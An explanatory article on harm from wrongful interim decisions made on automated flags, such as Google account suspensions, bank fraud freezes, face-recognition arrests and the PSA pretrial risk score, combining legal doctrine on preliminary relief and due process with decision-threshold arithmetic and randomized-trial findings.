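# AI errors in interim decisions where correction arrives after the harm

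## What is an interim decision, and why can a later correction fail to repair it?

An interim decision takes effect at once but stays open to fuller review later. Judges make one when they hold a defendant before trial, as do nurses who send a patient back to the waiting room, platforms that take down a post, and benefit offices that stop a payment while someone looks into a claim. They often act on a risk score, a face match, or a fraud flag, which may come from a machine-learning model, a plain statistical formula, or a program that compares two databases. A wrong output can cause anything from an afternoon's annoyance to half a year in detention, depending largely on how long the correction takes and how much it can restore.

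On 28 November 2026 a software engineer, Noah Dunnagan, posted a screenshot of his newly disabled Google account. Millions of people saw the post, an employee of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publicly promised a fix, and Dunnagan had the account back within a day, as Sharma reported in *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026). Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part". In its notice, Google had claimed that a bot created the account or used it alongside several others, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). Dunnagan later gave a more ordinary explanation, relayed in InternetUA's *Google розширює відновлення акаунтів через SMS* (2026), that he had activated a gift trial on the account after it had sat idle for a long time. Google's chief executive attributed the lockout to "automated account security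 signals", in a statement quoted in IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026), but that phrase could equally describe a learned model or a list of hand-written rules.

The error was minor compared with others of its kind, as it left a secondary account out of use for a day. By contrast, Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent about six months in jail after a false face match. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) covers her case.

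### From flag to restoration

Interim decisions in all these settings follow the same steps: a score or match, an action, a challenge, a review, and a restoration. The score takes a fraction of a second, and where software is allowed to act alone, the action follows just as fast. The person affected then waits through the remaining steps.

Some of the wait passes before the person knows about the decision. According to Google's *Your account is disabled*, the company emails or texts some owners, while others find out from an error message when they next try to sign in. The person then has to challenge the decision. Google requires an appeal form and a different email address, since owners can't read mail at the locked one. Someone in custody has to find a lawyer, and perhaps a bank statement or a witness. A patient whom a triage tool has wrongly rated as able to wait may have no way to challenge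 the rating except by getting visibly worse.

Most of the time a review takes is spent waiting in a queue. Google says account appeals usually take two business days, but some take longer. For some violations, it reviews at most two appeals. If the owner loses, Google may permanently disable the account and may also delete it.

People tend to forget the restoration step. A second developer, Ed Andersen, complained that same weekend that paying for fried chicken with his phone had frozen his Google Payments account. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income, which in turn got his YouTube channel suspended from the programme that pays its creators. Sharma points out that Andersen never lost his whole Google account, though many people who shared the story thought he had. Still, he lost three services one after another, and unfreezing the first would not necessarily restore the other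 two on the same day.

The time to correction, written T from here on, runs from the moment a wrong decision takes effect to the moment the person is back in their old position. Dunnagan's clock stopped when the account worked again. It did not stop when a Google employee promised a fix. As a sum:

T = time to notice + time to challenge + time in review + time to restore

From 1 December, Google let more owners unlock their accounts with a code sent to their phone, so some can get back in at once without waiting for a manual appeal. InternetUA notes that this option won't work in every case. The code doesn't make the original flag more accurate, but Google says it is working on that separately.

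A *false alarm* means acting against a person or a post when the facts did not call for it, as when Google locked out a rightful owner. A *miss* means failing to act when the facts did call for it, as when a thief with a stolen password keeps access to someone's mailbox. (In triage, a false alarm rates a case as more urgent than it is and a miss rates it as less urgent, so the miss is the error that leaves a sick person waiting.) The *interim default* is whatever happens to the person while the case waits. Under Google's *Verify your account*, for instance, a user whose details the company cannot confirm may be unable to pay or buy anything until it has checked their documents. Google could choose a different default and let small purchases through in the meantime. *Lasting harm* is the harm that remains after the decision-maker reverses the decision, such as the permanent loss of a folder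 of photographs.

### Declining to act is a decision too

Waiting for the review is not always safe, because allowing something in the meantime is also an interim decision. If a bank lets a suspicious transfer through and a thief empties the receiving account by morning, the money will still be gone even if reviewers then establish that the transfer was fraudulent. A court can release a defendant who then hurts someone. A platform can leave up a post containing somebody's home address, and removing it later won't make readers forget the address.

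The U.S. Supreme Court considered this problem in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), a case that did not involve software. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, had suspended a bank president without a hearing after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The statute gave the agency up to 30 days to hold a hearing once he asked for one, and another 60 to decide. A district court found this too slow, partly because under the agency's proposed schedule he would get a decision only after he had "suffered the full penalty" of the suspension.

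The Supreme Court disagreed. To judge how long a delay is tolerable, it weighed the importance of what the person stands to lose, the harm delay does to it, the government's reason for the delay, and "the likelihood that the interim decision may have been mistaken". It also considered the opposite error, reasoning that reinstating an indicted officer before anyone had weighed the evidence would threaten depositors just as much as never having suspended him. The Court even thought the officer could benefit from a slower review, because an agency that was rushed and unsure would probably leave the suspension in place.

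The judgment is a good defence of acting first, but it relies on an independent finding that a machine's flag usually lacks. The Court's most significant reason for tolerating 90 days was that a grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause. A face match or a fraud score doesn't include such a finding, so someone has to add one. The Court also reasoned that the suspension would do little further damage to a reputation already hurt by the indictment. That reasoning won't hold for a person nobody suspected until the software flagged them.

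### How harm grows with delay

Let H(T) be the total harm of an error that someone corrects at time T. It has two parts:

H(T) = A(T) + L(T)

A(T) is the harm accumulated up to T, and L(T) is the lasting harm. Each loss counts once, in A if the person bears it while waiting and in L if it continues or appears afterwards. If part of the person's old position can never be restored, T ends when everything recoverable has been restored, and the rest counts in L. L also depends on T, because some lasting harm occurs only when the wait is long.

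How much a faster correction helps depends on the shape of H. Suppose an organisation cuts its time to correction from five days to two.

If the harm is the same every day, the cut prevents three fifths of it. Lost income usually works this way. When a shop's Google business profile is suspended, the public can't see it, and Google resolves most appeals in three to five days, according to its *Fix suspended or disabled profiles*. During a backlog in August 2024, appeals took seven days or more, and some owners reported waiting about 15, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Business Profile Appeals Delayed Over 7 Days* (2024). If a shop loses the same amount of trade each day, waiting 15 days instead of five triples the harm of a wrongful suspension, even if Google makes no more mistakes than before.

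Faster correction helps much less when most of the harm comes early. A post, for example, gets most of its readers soon after it goes up. If the audience still to come halves every 12 hours (an invented figure), a platform that removes a post the moment it appears and restores it two days later has deprived it of about 94 percent of its readers. After five days, the loss is 99.9 percent. Cutting the appeal time from five days to two would therefore save only about six percent of the readers. Correction would have to come within hours to do much good.

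Some harm happens almost entirely at a deadline, such as when rent falls due or when it becomes too late for a treatment to work. If the rent is due on day four, a correction saves the tenancy if it takes two days but not if it takes five. If the rent was due on day one, neither correction helps. The average time to correction is close to useless for this kind of harm, because an office that averages three days may be missing most of the deadlines that matter or hardly any.

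Some harm outlasts the release. A person in jail may plead guilty because the plea gets them home sooner, or an employer may give their job to someone else in the second week. Releasing the person stops A(T) from growing but leaves L(T) unchanged, and the conviction or lost wages may harm them for years. A faster correction helps here only if it arrives before the plea or the dismissal, so the first few days can matter more than all the months that follow.

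Real cases mix these patterns. A locked Google account is a steady nuisance to someone who wants to read their mail. It may also shut them out of every other service where they use "Sign in with Google", and one of those may have a form due on Friday. There is also a much later deadline, because a disabled account may become eligible for deletion after a year, according to TechSpot.

### Reversing, restoring, compensating

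Reversing a decision changes the official outcome, for example by clearing an account of a violation, dropping a charge or recognising a claim as valid. Restoring the person means putting them back where they would have been without the error, which may take far longer or never be completed. Organisations count reversals because these are recorded in their own files, whereas restoration happens in the affected person's life.

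The gap between reversing a decision and repairing its harm shows up even in the mild Google case. The company said it had deleted no data, but TechSpot reports that other users replied on X that their own files and emails were missing when they eventually got back into suspended accounts. Nobody has counted these complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they do describe suspensions that were fully reversed while the data was only partly restored.

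Compensation pays for what restoration cannot return. It comes close to a complete repair when the loss was steady and in money, because back pay with interest covers most of the loss from a late benefit, though not the night without heating. It is hard even to name a sum for a post that was restored too late to matter. Lacsina reports in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that Lipps is asking for $10 million, but no sum would give her back those months. Seeking compensation also means another wait, usually with another challenge and review. Compensation fairly moves part of the cost of the error from the person harmed to whoever made it, and may make the organisation more careful, but H(T) is already complete by the time it is paid.

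### What speed adds

People made bad interim decisions long before computers. In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) asks what changes when a decision takes almost no time to make, and separates four aspects of speed: duration, timing, frequency and lived time.

Duration is how long it takes to reach a judgment. A very short duration can be a defect, because the facts needed to judge correctly may not exist yet. Susser imagines someone sending a message that threatens to kill a friend, who has just lured the sender to a surprise party. Later posts explain the threat, but a filter that judges the first post within a second acts before they appear. Susser also complained that the software of the day read context poorly. Language models have improved enormously since 2022, but even a better model can't use context that nobody has written yet.

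Timing is the point at which the decision-maker steps in. When a check took days, a bank often had to let a payment go through and try to recover it afterwards, but a check that takes milliseconds lets the bank stop the payment first. Susser worries that stopping things in advance becomes the default simply because it is possible, whether or not anyone has decided that it is a good idea. Each such shift turns a decision once made after the facts were known into an interim one.

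Frequency is how often the judgment recurs. A yearly assessment can wrongly flag someone only once a year, while constant monitoring can do so at any time. With an invented false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 per check, a blameless person's risk over a year is 0.01 percent with one check a year and about 3.6 percent with one a day, if each check errs independently. The errors probably aren't independent, since an account that looks normal today will mostly look normal tomorrow, so the true rise would be smaller. Even so, an operator who quotes only the error rate per check leaves out most of what the customer would want to know.

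Lived time is how the person experiences all this, and Susser says he is speculating about it. He suggests that people need time to understand a decision before they can accept or contest it, and that very fast and very frequent decisions may come to seem beyond challenge. If he is right, speeding up decisions will make some people slower to appeal and discourage others from trying.

When decisions are open to review, a faster first decision can also move the expense of errors into the appeals process, so the front office looks efficient while people elsewhere do the slow work. Susser is referring to the staff and expense of appeals. H(T) is a further burden shifted in this way, but it doesn't appear in the organisation's accounts at all because it falls on the person who is waiting.

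Speed is not bad in itself, and Susser does not claim that it is. Automation can also help users quickly, as when a code unlocks an account in a minute. It matters which steps get faster and for whom. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Facebook had two interim defaults. If its systems flagged an ordinary user's post, the post could come down immediately, while posts by politicians and celebrities in a programme called XCheck stayed up until better-trained staff had reviewed them. Dunnagan got a short T by luck, through a viral post and a contact inside Google. Sharma observes that most people in that position have only the appeal form.

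## How sure should a decision-maker be before acting ahead of review?

Suppose a bank's software flags an account for fraud. The bank can freeze the account now and investigate later, or leave it open until a reviewer has looked. Either choice may be a mistake, so the bank has to compare the harm each mistake would cause. It could also refer the case to someone else, but that has drawbacks of its own.

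Let p be the probability that action is warranted, which here means that someone really is committing fraud. If the bank freezes the account, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p, at a cost of H(T), the total harm of an error that someone corrects at time T. If it waits, it commits a miss with probability p. Call the cost of that miss M(T): the loss that happens because nobody acted before the review. The expected costs are:

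freeze now: (1 − p) × H(T)

wait for the review: p × M(T)

Freezing is the cheaper choice when p × M(T) is greater than (1 − p) × H(T). Solving for p gives the *action threshold*, written p*:

p* = H(T) / (H(T) + M(T))

The bank should freeze a flagged account before review if the probability that the flag is correct is above a threshold, which depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10 percent, so the bank can be right to act on a flag that is probably wrong.

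This derivation assumes that the freeze stops the whole loss and that the review reaches the right answer. If a freeze would stop only half of the fraud, M should include only that half. The derivation also assumes that p is the actual share of similar flagged cases in which action turns out to be warranted. A fraud score of 80 out of 100 can't be assumed to mean an 80 percent chance of fraud unless somebody has checked that it does.

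### A frozen account

In an invented case, a wrongful freeze costs the customer £20 a day, plus £200 after five days, perhaps because a rent payment bounces. An unstopped fraud costs £1,000 at once.

| Time to correction | Cost of a wrongful freeze | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | £20 | 2.0% |
| 4 days | £80 | 7.4% |
| 6 days | £320 | 24.2% |
| 10 days | £400 | 28.6% |
| 30 days | £800 | 44.4% |
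| 40 days | £1,000 | 50.0% |

Suppose one flag in four turns out to be a real fraud. The bank should freeze the flagged accounts if it can correct mistakes within a day, but not if correction takes ten days, because the three innocent customers would then lose £1,200 between them to prevent one £1,000 fraud. The break-even point is about 6.7 days. A review backlog can therefore make a freeze unjustified even though the model is as accurate as before.

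The threshold for acting before review more than triples between day four and day six, mostly because of the missed rent. An office that knows when its customers' bills are due could benefit more from a review on day four than from a much better model.

### When delay drops out

A longer wait does not always raise the threshold. Suppose the freeze costs £20 a day and the thief, instead of taking £1,000 at once, drains £60 a day until somebody stops it. After T days the losses are 20T and 60T, so:

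p* = 20T / (20T + 60T) = 25%

The length of the review, T, cancels out, so the bank should freeze the same accounts whether the review takes a day or a month. A faster review would still reduce the total harm. Delay changes the threshold only when the loss from wrongly freezing an account and the loss from wrongly leaving it open grow differently, usually because one of them involves a deadline, causes lasting harm, or occurs all at once.

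A slower review can even lower the threshold. If a freeze costs the customer £200 on the first day and nothing afterwards, while a thief would take £40 a day, the threshold falls from 83 percent for a one-day review to 33 percent for a ten-day one. The longer review strengthens the case for a freeze because it gives the thief more time to steal but doesn't add to the harm the freeze does.

The two losses may also stop growing at different times. M stops when the reviewer decides, because the bank can then act, but H keeps growing until the customer has the account back. In the steady example, if the review takes ten days and restoring the account takes another ten, H is £400 and M is £600, and the threshold rises from 25 to 40 percent. An organisation that measures only its review time will leave out the harm done while accounts are being restored and set its threshold too low.

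### The same rule in court

American lawyers arrived at this rule through the preliminary injunction, a court order that requires or forbids an action until the court decides the case. The judge has to rule on an incomplete record, often in a hurry. In a 1978 article, the law professor John Leubsdorf argued that judges should choose the course with the smaller probable loss of rights, counting only losses that can't be repaired later.

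His main example, which Mullenix (1987) describes in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, involves a welfare claimant who says an agency owes him another $20 a month. The money would let him buy food in bulk, so it is worth $32 a month to him. The final judgment is five months away. The claimant is too poor to repay anything if he loses, and the agency is immune from claims for past months if he wins, so neither side can recover its losses. The judge gives the claimant a 40 percent chance of winning. Refusing the order has an expected cost of 40 percent of $160, or $64, and granting it has an expected cost of 60 percent of $100, or $60. The judge should therefore order the payments, although the claimant will probably lose. Both stakes grow by the month, so T cancels here too, and the threshold is 38.5 percent however far away the judgment is.

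Leubsdorf's rule became a formula in Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, an appeals court's judgment about a manufacturer of surgical staplers that had tried to drop its distributor. Posner wrote that a judge should grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants. With M in place of Hp and H in place of Hd, this is the condition for freezing the account.

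Posner counted only irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money would not repair. The distributor was holding between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers. Courts can normally order compensation for a loss on such stock, but the manufacturer was insolvent and probably couldn't have paid. Whether a financial loss is irreparable can therefore depend on who owes the money. To cover the opposite error, the distributor had posted a $5 million bond, which a bank doesn't normally do when it freezes an account. The manufacturer could claim from the bond if the injunction proved wrong, though Posner recognised that this money might come too late to save the company.

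H(T) is broader than Posner's irreparable harm because it includes losses that someone later compensates. The legal scholars Ofer Grosskopf and Barak Medina have defended a similar approach. As Brooks (2023) summarizes their argument in *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies*, courts should count any real loss in full even if someone will compensate it.

Judges have used the formula without filling in numbers. In *MidCon* (1986), a takeover dispute that Mullenix describes, a federal court found that wrongly granting the injunction and wrongly refusing it would do roughly equal damage, so the plaintiff needed a better than even chance of winning. The judge thought the plaintiff's case was a "long shot" and refused the injunction.

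### A hearing before the loss, or after it

The U.S. Constitution's guarantee of due process also raises the question of whether a government must hear from a person before taking something away from them or can hold the hearing afterward.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required New York to hold a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments. The state had been offering a full hearing only afterwards. The Court reasoned that an eligible recipient might have nothing to live on during the wait. Most of the harm of a wrongful cut-off would come early, and back payments couldn't undo it. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the state would rarely recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. He also predicted that, to guard against this, officials would investigate new applicants for longer before paying them, so protecting existing recipients would make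 new applicants wait longer.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any extra safeguard
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of that safeguard

The Court thought that disabled workers were less likely than welfare recipients to be destitute, because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and that written medical reports made errors less likely. It noted that anyone who won would get back pay, but acknowledged that the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that after the benefits stopped, the Eldridge family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. The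 majority had treated the harm as a steady loss of money, but this family also faced deadlines for keeping their home and furniture.

The *Mathews* factors include the value of finding out more before acting, which the action threshold leaves out. In the frozen accounts example, when corrections take ten days and 40 percent of flags are correct, the bank should freeze the flagged accounts because 40 percent is above the 28.6 percent threshold. But out of every 100 frozen customers, 60 have done nothing wrong, and together they lose £24,000. If phoning each customer before the freeze would clear half of those 60, the calls would save £12,000, or £120 each. The bank should phone first if a call costs less than that and the delay doesn't give a thief time to empty the account.

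*Culley v. Marshall* (2024) concerned two Alabama women whose cars police seized after arresting other people who were using them. The women wanted an early hearing on whether the police could keep the cars while the state sought permanent ownership. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that they were entitled to a timely forfeiture hearing but not to a separate, earlier hearing. The majority relied on the Court's earlier seizure cases instead of the *Mathews* factors. Without an early check on p, an owner's main protection is a short T. State courts eventually found in favour of both owners, but one of those rulings came about 20 months after the seizure.

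### Keeping the choice open

A reversible decision has an advantage over an irreversible one because new information may arrive. Economists call this advantage *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the development of wild land. If a developer floods a valley for a dam, later evidence that the valley was worth more untouched comes too late. Keeping the valley for now is therefore worth something extra, even to a planner who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year, showing that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

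Brooks applies the idea to a judge deciding whether to postpone an execution. The judge thinks the execution is lawful, but sees a 40 percent chance that another year of evidence would change her mind. Nobody can correct an unlawful execution, but if she postpones a lawful one, the state can carry it out a year later. Brooks considers a ten-year period and counts each year equally. A wrongful execution leaves things contrary to the law for all ten years, and a wrongful postponement for one, so the threshold for allowing the execution is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The judge is only 60 percent sure that it is lawful, so she should postpone it.

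Brooks asks how much of each choice's effect will become irreversible before the final decision. Keeping a prisoner alive for a year costs the state a tenth as much as imprisoning him for ten years, but an execution takes full effect at once.

The threshold formula already includes option value if H counts everything the review cannot undo and M counts only the loss up to the review, so it needs no separate term. Option value is more useful for choosing between possible actions. For example, a bank can reverse a block on outgoing transfers more easily than an account closure. The advantage of reversibility also depends on the review producing new information, so there is little point in keeping the choice open if the reviewer looks only at the score that triggered the freeze.

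In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, Bray (2026) argues that the main purpose of interim relief is to preserve options. A court may need to stop a defendant from demolishing a disputed house, because no judgment can save it after the demolition. On this view, the judge's guess about who will win matters only because it affects how likely each irreparable loss is. Bray has the same concern in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, which describes the injunction as a "hold in place" order that courts increasingly treat as an early ruling on the merits.

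Bray wants judges to put time limits on these orders and revisit them as evidence comes in. In the bank's case, a freeze could lapse after four days unless a reviewer renewed it. That would cap the cost of a false alarm at £80 and lower the threshold to 7.4 percent. However, if the freeze lapsed before anyone reviewed it, a thief could take the £1,000, so the time limit works only if the bank has enough reviewers to meet it.

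### Does the law already contain the answer?

Brooks accepts option value but rejects the rest of Posner's formula. He argues that legislators already weighed the harms when they wrote the law, so a judge who weighs them again counts them twice. He compares multiplying a legal probability by a harm to multiplying a patient's body mass index by their waist size, which both indicate obesity but have no obvious meaning as a product. Where the available choices are about equally reversible, he thinks the court should go with whichever side has the better legal case, which amounts to a threshold of 50 percent.

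This criticism is strongest when the uncertainty is about law, such as what a treaty means. In the bank's case, p is the probability of an event, and Brooks accepts that it makes sense to multiply the loss from an uncertain event by its probability, as courts do when they ask whether a precaution would have been worth taking. His argument still limits public bodies. If a statute sets how much evidence an official needs before stopping a benefit, the agency can't substitute a lower threshold because its own estimate of the harms favours one.

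### Nobody knows the harms exactly

A more practical objection is that the formula depends on numbers nobody has. Lichtman (2002), in *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief*, points out that courts are usually as unsure about the harms as about who will win, so relying on their estimate of the harms cannot protect them from misjudging the case.

How much this matters depends on p. Suppose the true harm of a ten-day freeze could be anywhere from half to double the bank's £400 estimate. The threshold then lies somewhere between 16.7 and 44.4 percent. The bank should wait if only 5 percent of flags are correct and freeze if 90 percent are, wherever the threshold falls in that range. It needs a better estimate only if p is between 16.7 and 44.4 percent. A bank can get one more easily than a judge can, because it freezes many accounts and the formula needs only the average harm for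 cases of that kind. It could ask a sample of customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen what the freeze had cost them.

Random errors in the estimates partly cancel over many cases, but errors in one direction do not. In *Irreparable Benefits*, Lichtman (2007) observes that courts tend to underestimate harms that are hard to prove, because the rules of evidence are strict about speculative losses. An organisation that counts only the complaints it receives will probably make the same mistake. Underestimating H lowers the threshold, so the bank will freeze too many accounts.

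Lichtman's main point is that the formula ignores what people wrongly gain. If a court wrongly refuses to stop a patent infringer, the patent holder loses sales and the infringer gets a head start that may be impossible to take back. He would add the defendant's benefit from a wrongful refusal, Bd, and the plaintiff's benefit from a wrongful grant, Bp:

P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp)

If one side's gain always equals the other's loss, this reduces to Posner's formula. The threshold is 50 percent if each side would gain from one error exactly what it would lose from the opposite error, because the harms then cancel.

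When organisations make interim decisions, wrongful gains matter most for the incentives they create. Suppose the bank must refund the whole £1,000 of any fraud it misses but bears only £10 of the £400 that a ten-day wrongful freeze costs. Its own threshold for freezing an account would be £10 / £1,010, or about 1 percent, compared with 28.6 percent if everyone's losses were counted. Even without malice, the bank would freeze accounts on flags that were wrong 98 times out of 100.

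Richard Brooks (not the Brooks mentioned above) and Warren Schwartz suggested making whoever wants the interim action pay for mistakes. Courts would grant an injunction to any plaintiff who has some legal claim and posts a bond covering the defendant's damages. Leubsdorf (2007), in *Preliminary Injunctions*, replied that courts should still consider both the merits and irreparable injury. He has the better argument where lasting harm is at stake, since no bond would have put the Eldridge family back in their home on the day they lost it. But charging the bank for its false alarms would at least bring its threshold for acting closer to the right one.

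Mullenix objects to using calculation at all. She shows that the answer in the welfare example reverses if the judge lowers the claimant's chance from 40 to 38 percent. It reverses again if the claimant says the money is worth $35 a month to him instead of $32. She calls the resulting objectivity illusory because the judge is still guessing but can now use the formula to justify the guess.

At 38 percent, the two expected losses differ by only $1.20, so the flip is less worrying than it looks. Answers change easily only near the threshold, where the choice matters least. Mullenix also argues that probabilities suit dice and cards but not lawsuits, since no two lawsuits are alike. That objection is fair for a single trial but much weaker for a system that flags thousands of accounts and can later check how many flags were right.

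Her worry about manipulation is harder to answer. In court, each side can challenge the other's figures, whereas a bank or benefit office chooses p, H and M by itself and may never publish them. Posner had said he did not want to force judges into a "quantitative straitjacket". Douglas Laycock, a leading scholar of legal remedies whom Bray quotes, thought the formula was useful for showing how the factors relate but misleading because it represents each as a single number. He would have judges compare strong cases with weak ones, and repairable harms with irreparable ones. An organisation can do this too, and should publish a range for each figure with its reasons.

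### Should liberty have a price?

When corrections took one day, the threshold for freezing an account was about a 2 percent chance of fraud. At exactly 2 percent, the bank freezes 49 blameless customers for every fraud it stops. Those customers lose £980 in total, and the freeze saves £1,000. Most people would probably accept a £20 inconvenience on those terms.

The same arithmetic is much harder to accept for detention. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful detention, the formula gives a threshold of 1 percent, and 99 of every 100 people detained at that level would be blameless. The total expected loss may be smaller, but those 99 people lose their freedom for everyone else's safety. Lichtman allows that, on some plausible moral views, wrongly taking away a freedom is worse than wrongly leaving someone with it.

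A defender of the formula can account for this view by raising H. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful detention is ten times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold is about 91 percent. But for any finite H, a large enough M will still justify detaining someone who is probably innocent, so raising H won't satisfy someone who thinks the state may never do that.

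A minimum standard of evidence answers the objection better. Under this rule, a decision-maker may act only if p is above both the action threshold and a fixed floor, however much harm not acting could cause. Bray proposes a similar rule for injunctions, which he would refuse unless the plaintiff's case raises at least a serious legal question. In *FDIC v. Mallen*, the grand jury's finding of probable cause served as the floor. The floor should be higher for jailing someone than for freezing a bank account.

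People who reject even this compromise would have to rule out detention before trial whenever guilt is in doubt. Some defendants would then hurt someone while awaiting trial. A floor would still allow some of that harm, but it would protect people from decisions based on very weak evidence. It also guards against bad estimates of M, which may be little more than guesses for rare and terrible events.

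## What happens when someone is detained on a wrong score or match?

Most people arrested in the United States first appear before a judge 24 to 48 hours later. In many places the hearing lasts between ten seconds and a few minutes, often over a video link from the jail, according to Dobbie and Yang's *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2021). The judge decides whether the person, who has not yet been found guilty, will wait for the outcome of the case at home or in jail.

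Police may arrest someone because a face-recognition program matched their photograph to an image of a suspect, and the judge may then see a software-generated score that estimates how the person will behave if released. A wrong match leads police to accuse someone who had nothing to do with the crime. Errors in the score are harder to prove than wrong matches, but they are much better studied.

### From criminal record to recommendation

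The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the most prominent of these scores. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions give it to judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of an event, with the results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The review found only one deployed criminal risk tool that used more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

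The PSA has nine inputs: the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, mainly past convictions and missed court dates. Race and gender are not among them. From these it produces three outputs:

- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date
- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime
- a yes-or-no flag for an elevated risk of a new violent crime

A second formula, the Decision-Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation about bail and supervision. The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction adapts the second formula to its own laws, resources and tolerance for risk. Two people with identical records and PSA scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties. The judge does not have to follow the recommendation.

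None of the score's inputs measures the strength of the evidence, so someone the police arrested by mistake gets the same score as a guilty person with the same record and charge.

### What judges did with the score

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomized trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The judge then chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must pay to get out.

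Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Judges who hadn't seen the PSA's recommendation disagreed with it in 30 percent of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not make their decisions measurably more accurate. The study counted a decision as a false alarm if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.

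The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the PSA alone had determined the decisions. They could calculate only a range, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. The PSA clearly produced more false alarms than the judges. For new violent crime, the judges did better as long as a false alarm was at least about a third as bad as a miss. The researchers tested ratios of the two harms up to a hundred to one in either direction and found none at which the PSA alone was clearly better.

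They gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, which also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges imposed it. Llama 3 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so this result is a poor guide to what a current model could do. But a better model would still have had only the PSA's inputs, while the judges also had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

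*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial. It found that the score changed decisions most visibly for people it rated as risky. Among those with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the judge could see the PSA, compared with 58 percent when the judge could not. Most of the difference was in people given bail of $500 or less instead. If the score was wrong about some of those people, they had to find money they otherwise wouldn't have needed.

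These changes had no detectable effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. In the group with the PSA, 28 percent of people were accused of a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the group without it. Danser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, the score separated risky people from safe ones poorly, as people with different scores missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. Second, only about 5 percent of people seemed to behave differently depending on the judge's bail decision.

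### The same score in Utah

A larger trial in four Utah counties covered 9,855 first arrests. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges made the first decision about release without a hearing, so neither the arrested person nor a lawyer could say anything. The judge decided from a file containing the charges, an officer's sworn statement of a paragraph or two, any criminal records the judge chose to look up, and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA.

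The recommendations were about as lenient in Utah as in Dane County, but the judges in Utah were less lenient. The percentages below come from adding up the case counts in the two trials.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which the PSA recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Share released without cash bail when the judge did not see the PSA | 75% | 18% |
| Share released without cash bail when the judge saw the PSA | 74% | 24% |

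In Utah, showing judges the PSA score raised the rate of release without cash bail from 18.3 to 23.6 percent. With nearly 5,000 cases in each group, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In Dane County, the score pushed some decisions towards release and others towards bail, so the overall rate hardly changed. The PSA's effect thus depends heavily on how strict local judges already are, and it could cause needless bail in one county while preventing it in another.

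Some people ordered released without cash bail stay in jail because of another case or an immigration hold, while some who are given cash bail pay it and leave. The table therefore shows how the score changed what judges ordered, but only roughly how many people stayed in jail.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found no sign that judges rely on it too much. In Virginia, where judges see a risk score at sentencing, the score's influence decreased over time. Their review covers research up to 2025 and does not discuss the Utah trial, but the trial's rise of about five points is still modest next to the 65 percent of cases in which the PSA recommended release.

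### Could a better score do more?

Studies that compare algorithms with judges have had mixed results. In the most favourable one in the review, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated its decisions. Using the model could have reduced crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent with no change in jailing, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The judges had released people with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 percent risk. In their worst errors, they tended to be too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones.

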